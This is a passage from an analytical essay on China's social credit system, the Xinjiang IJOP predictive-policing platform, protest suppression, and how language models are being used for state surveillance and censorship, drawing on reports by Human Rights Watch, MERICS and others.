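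Officials circulated a draft social credit law internally in December 2020 and published one for comment in November 2022. Table.Media's *New social credit law* (2022) called the public draft a trial balloon. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the law as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the national legislature's work plan as revised that April, does not include the law among the 34 bills scheduled for review or the others named for preparation, although it leaves room for additions.

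For now, the main limits come from two catalogues, one of the records that agencies may collect and one of the penalties they may impose. A notice of 14 March 2025 from the NDRC, the government's economic planning commission, put the current versions into force for two years. The official explanation of the penalties, NDRC's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2025), lists 14 measures, including restrictions on spending, leaving the country, holding certain posts and continuing in education. Public bodies may not impose harsher measures unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows it. This restrains city governments that want to go further, but the central government can still add a penalty without passing a law.

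### Punishment without a score

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that the popular picture of social credit was wrong. *Navigating Through The Fog* (Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch, Trauth-Goik and colleagues, 2026) calls the system haphazard, fragmented and often dysfunctional, and says it affects businesses more than individuals. The title of Daum's article for the Jamestown Foundation calls it "Far From a Panopticon". According to MERICS, political surveillance is done through other, more secretive systems, including those the police use.

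But a blacklist can do serious harm without a score, and several cases are political. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who withdrew their children from schools over compulsory teaching in Mandarin. Deng and colleagues cite the investigative reporter Liu Hu. The authorities pursued him through the courts after he exposed corruption in 2013, and he was later blacklisted. Xiao's warning about political consequences was therefore partly right. These sources give no totals, so it is hard to say how common political listings are.

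Deng and colleagues also say that the 2018 travel rules applied to people who were only under police investigation. The text of the rules is narrower, at least for offences at airports and on aircraft, where the restrictions apply only after an administrative punishment or a finding of criminal liability.

Xiao's complaint about due process holds up better than his account of the score. He wrote that people might not be told they were on a list and would find it hard to appeal. The courts' rules require a warning, but MERICS found the safeguards against wrongful punishment underdeveloped. It also found penalties out of proportion to the offence. One company that had failed to pay about 600 yuan was on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on billion-yuan loans, and some state schools turned away children because their parents were listed debtors.

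Daum accepts much of this. In *Untrustworthy*, he notes that China has neither independent courts nor free media that might check abuses. On Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, he acknowledges that social credit could make tracking easier by gathering existing records under one identity number. This is close to Xiao's central point about linking people to their activities, and it doesn't depend on anyone having a score.

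### What Chinese people think of it

Deng and colleagues report that in some polls and media interviews, people generally support social credit and expect it to increase trust, while other sources find mixed views. They add that even where trust in the system is high, few people take part because they worry about its algorithms and the security of their data. MERICS cites a survey by the newspaper China Youth Daily in which 83.9 percent of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it. The same person may be glad that courts pursue debtors and still fear being listed by mistake.

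These results are all hard to interpret. In *Navigating Through The Fog*, Fan Liang, who teaches at Duke Kunshan University near Shanghai, describes censorship of survey questions and participants who censor themselves or distrust foreign researchers. Ollier-Malaterre's interviewees often knew little about the system. A respondent who says they approve of "social credit" could be thinking of debt collection, a city's perks or Sesame Credit.

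### AI and the missing score

When MERICS examined the system, many officials were running it with spreadsheets and WeChat. For some types of offence, only 10 to 25 percent of blacklist records reached the central databases. The government also seemed wary of automation, and a 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties signalled that a person should review evidence collected digitally.

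AI could make a real score easier to build. In a study published in October 2026, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, argues that algorithms can turn people's online and offline activities into scores and use them to predict behaviour, according to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026). He warns that without strict limits, a tool for managing risk could become one for monitoring behaviour. The study acknowledges that only a limited number of Chinese cities rate their residents and that the system is still fragmented. Lin's examples of how governments already use such data include a platform in Anhui province that finds low-income people who may qualify for welfare.

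## Combining the data: policing in Xinjiang and the attempt to prevent protest

Xiao thought that once the police could combine all this data, Xinjiang's "predictive-policing tactics" might spread nationwide "in the months to come", and AI would let the state stop opposition before it started. Predictive policing means using data to choose which people or places to target before the police know of any offence. Police in Xinjiang detained people based on pooled data, and leaked documents and software show much about how they did it.

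### How the IJOP works

In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to predict terrorism by collating data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity. One of its subsidiaries supplied the IJOP, which officials in Xinjiang use through a phone app. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of that app, which Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they learned what officers had to do but not exactly how the central system picked its targets.

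The IJOP takes data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Gates at some checkpoints read the phones of people who think they are only showing an identity card. The system also draws on records of parcels, electricity use and petrol purchases. Officials collect the rest in person, including height and blood type. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials, many from ordinary government offices and state firms, to visit people at home. All the data goes into a file under the person's national identity number.

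The system then looks for irregularities and sends an officer an alert, which the app calls an "investigative mission".

| What triggers the alert | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity | Whether the cause is new appliances, building work, farming or tools with no domestic use |
| Someone other than the registered owner buys petrol for a car | The reason, and whether it is suspicious |
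| A phone, identity card or car goes "off-grid" | Why it disappeared |
| Someone stays abroad "too long" | The reason for the trip, contacts abroad and what is on the person's phone |
| Someone's relative gets a new phone number | Why the relative got it |

The menu of reasons for a missing identity card includes "political education", so the police system could send an officer to ask what had happened to someone the state had put in a camp.

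The officer questions the person or their family and fills in a form. On some forms, the officer records whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further. Officers at checkpoints can receive more direct alerts, with instructions to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

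A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin described what this was like for her family. Police rang her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When she said 11 years, they told her she was lying and that it was seven. Frightened, she cut off the call by accident, then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the SIM card and using it to call Aylin.

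None of this requires much artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appeared to run on simple conditional statements, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". An official can write such a rule without any evidence that it finds criminals. A machine-learning program would instead use records of people who had and had not committed offences to work out which behaviour distinguished them. The central system may do some of this, but the app shows no clear sign of it.

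Leaked police bulletins from 2017, part of the China Cables, also describe rules. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019), a translation on the Tunisian news site Inkyfada, lists 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times. A later bulletin describes weighted "tags". Someone with several tags gets a higher risk level and harsher treatment, which sounds more like adding up points than machine learning.

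### What happened to the people it flagged

That later bulletin, Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), also reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 percent) to "education and training", the official name for the camps. They criminally detained another 706 and put 2,096 under "preventative surveillance". The bulletin describes a further 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained".

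These outcomes leave only 419 people unaccounted for, and the bulletin gives no figure for people whom officers cleared. According to the bulletin, some checks failed because the people flagged had moved away, were using other people's documents, or were dead. Another order, Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), required officials to put terrorism suspects into "concentrated training" if they could not yet rule out the suspicion. An innocent person therefore depended on an official's willingness to vouch for them.

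Nobody can tell from these figures how well the IJOP predicts anything, because once the police have locked someone up, there is no way to find out whether that person would have committed a crime.

Beijing justifies this policing as a fight against terrorism. Xinjiang had suffered real violence, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014, and the government said in March 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. The app tells officers to look for violent videos and for the families of suicide bombers. But most of its triggers have no obvious connection with terrorism, and Human Rights Watch concluded that fighting terrorism was not a central goal. The government's own numbers also make its case harder to believe. In a single week, four prefectures sent more people to the camps than the number of terrorists the state says it arrested in the whole region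 in about five years.

Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates of up to a million people in the camps. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

Much less is public about how the system works today, because the app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from November 2017. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) refers to "AI-driven risk scoring" in Xinjiang but doesn't explain how it works. The 2024 school contract from Yanqi shows that institutions there were still buying surveillance equipment, but not how police now choose suspects.

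### Did Xinjiang's methods spread?

Xinjiang's policing methods did not spread nationwide within months, and several of them had come from elsewhere. Beijing tried out the "grid" system, which divides a city into small units for closer monitoring, in 2004. Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's party secretary, brought the model of street-corner police stations from Tibet. The idea of organising police work around pooled intelligence came from Britain, and the Ministry of Public Security adopted it in 2003. Similar software in another province may therefore share the IJOP's origins without being derived from it.

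In *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, Zheng (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW on a similar platform, designed for the police in Zhangjiakou, a ski resort city near Beijing. A researcher who calls himself NetAskari found it on an unsecured website. It had files on almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, including NetAskari himself. Its designers meant it to record which train seat a person occupied, import photographs from ski-lift gates and draw a graph of who met whom. It could also alert the police when someone with a "trackable" tag arrived. According to NDTV's *China's Digital Gaze*, the platform had close to 12,000 entries, and several of the 300 or more foreign reporters among them had never been to Zhangjiakou.

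However, the platform was a demonstration version. NetAskari notes in *Sharp Eyes* that it had no live data and that every person had the same "risk level" of 63 percent, which was probably a placeholder. The passport photographs and phone numbers were real, but the movement records are harder to judge. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) recounts that the journalist Sophia Yan found 78 sightings of herself at one intersection, but a demo could mix genuine records with invented ones.

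A police purchase is better evidence of demand for such a system than a demo is. NetAskari's *Tracking China's mass surveillance capabilities via abandoned online dashboards* found that police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a contract worth about $200,000 in 2025 for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System". That is a small sum for a system meant to combine everything about a person, and the tender can't show whether it works.

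Joining up local systems has been slow. Weber explains that cities and provinces bought from different companies, and that police software often doesn't work with other services in the same city. By October 2025 two groups of neighbouring provinces and cities, one around Beijing and one around Shanghai, were sharing data. Together they have about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet still had to pass through layers of officials. The IJOP seems not to have been connected to other provinces' systems in 2017. Its menus let an officer report that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", which a connected system would presumably have recorded already.

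Evidence so far shows that police outside Xinjiang want detailed profiles and automatic alerts, and that some have bought them. None of these records shows those police using alerts to send thousands of people a week to camps. Tibet may be the closest parallel. According to Human Rights in China, a 2026 report by the International Campaign for Tibet describes pre-emptive policing, grid surveillance and mass DNA databases there.

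### Can the police stop a protest in advance?

Human Rights Watch, one of Xiao's main sources, was already sceptical about how much the technology could do. Its *China's Bumbling Police State* (2018), published a few days before Xiao's essay, accepted that Xi was building a "digital totalitarian state" but warned that his aims were "not so easily realized".

Tracing protesters is much easier than preventing a protest. After a demonstration, police can check which phones were nearby and which faces the cameras recorded. To prevent one, they have to know which of many angry people will act, and when. Police can also try to detect a crowd as it forms. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes designs by Geedge, the firewall exporter, for detecting abnormal gatherings at particular places. Some of Geedge's tracking features were still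 in development.

The largest test came in 2022. On 13 October a man hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge demanding elections and the removal of Xi. The authorities did not prevent the protest, but they have reportedly held him ever since. In late November, after ten people died in a fire in a locked-down part of Urumqi, thousands of people in several cities protested against Covid restrictions. Weber writes that these were probably the largest anti-government demonstrations since 1989. According to Carrozza and colleagues, the movement had been growing for months.

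Weber's other example is from 2024, when tens of thousands of students in Henan province cycled 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many of them for breakfast. Zhengzhou already had substantial surveillance, and The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019) opens there. Officials watched the rides for weeks, then abruptly banned them in November when bicycles blocked the highway. The rides were not a protest, so they are weak evidence about political policing, but the officials had all the data they needed and still misjudged what would happen.

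Smaller protests are common. The China Dissent Monitor, run by the American non-profit Freedom House, is the last public database of grassroots protests in China, according to The Strategist. Freedom House (2026) logged 14,347 cases of dissent from June 2022 to the end of 2025. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) records 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier.

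That fall could mean that the police are preventing protests, but Freedom House attributes much of it to heavier censorship. Its researchers rely partly on social media posts, and when they checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, two-thirds had disappeared. If censors delete the evidence of a protest before the researchers find it, the protest isn't counted.

The count also can't include protests that surveillance prevented. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may well be suppressing some dissent, and say it has made anonymous organising much harder. Most recorded protests concern money. Homeowners led 36 percent of those in the second quarter of 2026, and workers led 24 percent. A government might tolerate a crowd demanding unpaid wages while breaking up any group that wanted a new political party. The police clearly can't stop all organised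 opposition, which is what Xiao wrote about, but they may be better at stopping it than the thousands of local protests suggest.

### Informers and machines

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks people matter more than technology. In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article that Weber quotes, he argues that the Communist Party has relied for decades on millions of informers and spies, often unpaid, and that "without a network of this size, the system could not function". Police officers still have to inspect internet cafés and visit dissidents, and a police visit is more frightening than a camera.

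The IJOP supports much of Pei's case. Its alerts had no effect until an official visited someone's home, and one official in Xinjiang complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up that their eyes were red. But the software changed whom officials visited, because it flagged things an informer is unlikely to notice, such as a rise in a neighbour's electricity bill or a cousin's new SIM card.

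Weber concedes that Pei is right about the present but replies that machines will take over the physical work too. In March 2025, police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, which works alongside drones and driverless cars. Weber also argues that cameras give leaders in Beijing a source of information that local officials can't distort, whereas informers report through those officials.

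For now, police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and the police describe their machines as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". In 2025 the computer company Lenovo launched a system that it says can carry out decisions about running a city as well as suggest them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first cities to get it, and people there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber imagines an officer telling such a system to make sure a protest never happens again. In this scenario, which he labels hypothetical, the system identifies everyone involved, bars them from public transport and assigns each an hour a day with an indoctrination chatbot. He gives no example of a city that has tried this.

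### What language models add

Chinese officials were paying people to monitor online opinion long before they could use large language models. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analysed about 3,100 procurement notices and related documents dating back to 2007. Much of the work has gone to private companies. *Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026) draws on more than 3,000 public procurement documents and interviews with a dozen people involved. Ong's later essay, *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026), puts the industry's value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The companies look for sensitive words, flood platforms with propaganda and suppress troublesome posts.

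Ong argues that this stops online anger from turning into street protests, which makes it the most likely example of the prevention that Xiao expected. It limits how far a complaint spreads, so nobody has to predict who will protest. Unlike the platforms that Stockmann and Luo describe, opinion-monitoring companies have no commercial reason to restrain surveillance, because they sell it. Procurement documents can show what officials bought, but researchers can't use them to count the protests that officials avoided.

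Language models could make this work cheaper because they can recognise a complaint that contains no banned word. A dataset of 133,000 items that leaked in 2025 suggests that someone was preparing a model for censorship, but the dataset's origin is unknown. A 2026 paper that Xiao co-wrote found that Chinese chatbots still relied on older methods to block sensitive subjects. Kimi K3, a recent model, avoided answering when Human Rights in China asked it what happened on 4 June 1989.

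There is firmer evidence that security agencies use language models to compile files on people. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese government-aligned operation, which had used its Claude models since December 2025. According to Human Rights in China's summary, the operators produced dossiers and daily situation reports on targets such as Catholic cardinals in Asia, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. Actors linked to state security bodies also used Claude to target people organising Tiananmen commemorations. OpenAI had earlier reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents. In each case the models sped up work that a good clerk could have done.

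The leaked Geedge files contain the closest match to Xiao's forecast. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found minutes and progress reports in which the company's researchers explored using language models to combine people's locations, contacts and browsing. The researchers wanted to profile "harmful" individuals and anticipate what those people would do next, and with whom. This was research, and Benson and Goldstein say the system's current capabilities are unclear.

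In 2024 the Geedge researchers complained of "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run large models. They shifted towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores people, places and the links between them as a network. Benson and Goldstein credit American export controls with slowing the work and want the controls tightened. The timing fits their explanation, but the files end in 2024, so they can't show whether Geedge has since obtained enough chips or learned to work without them.
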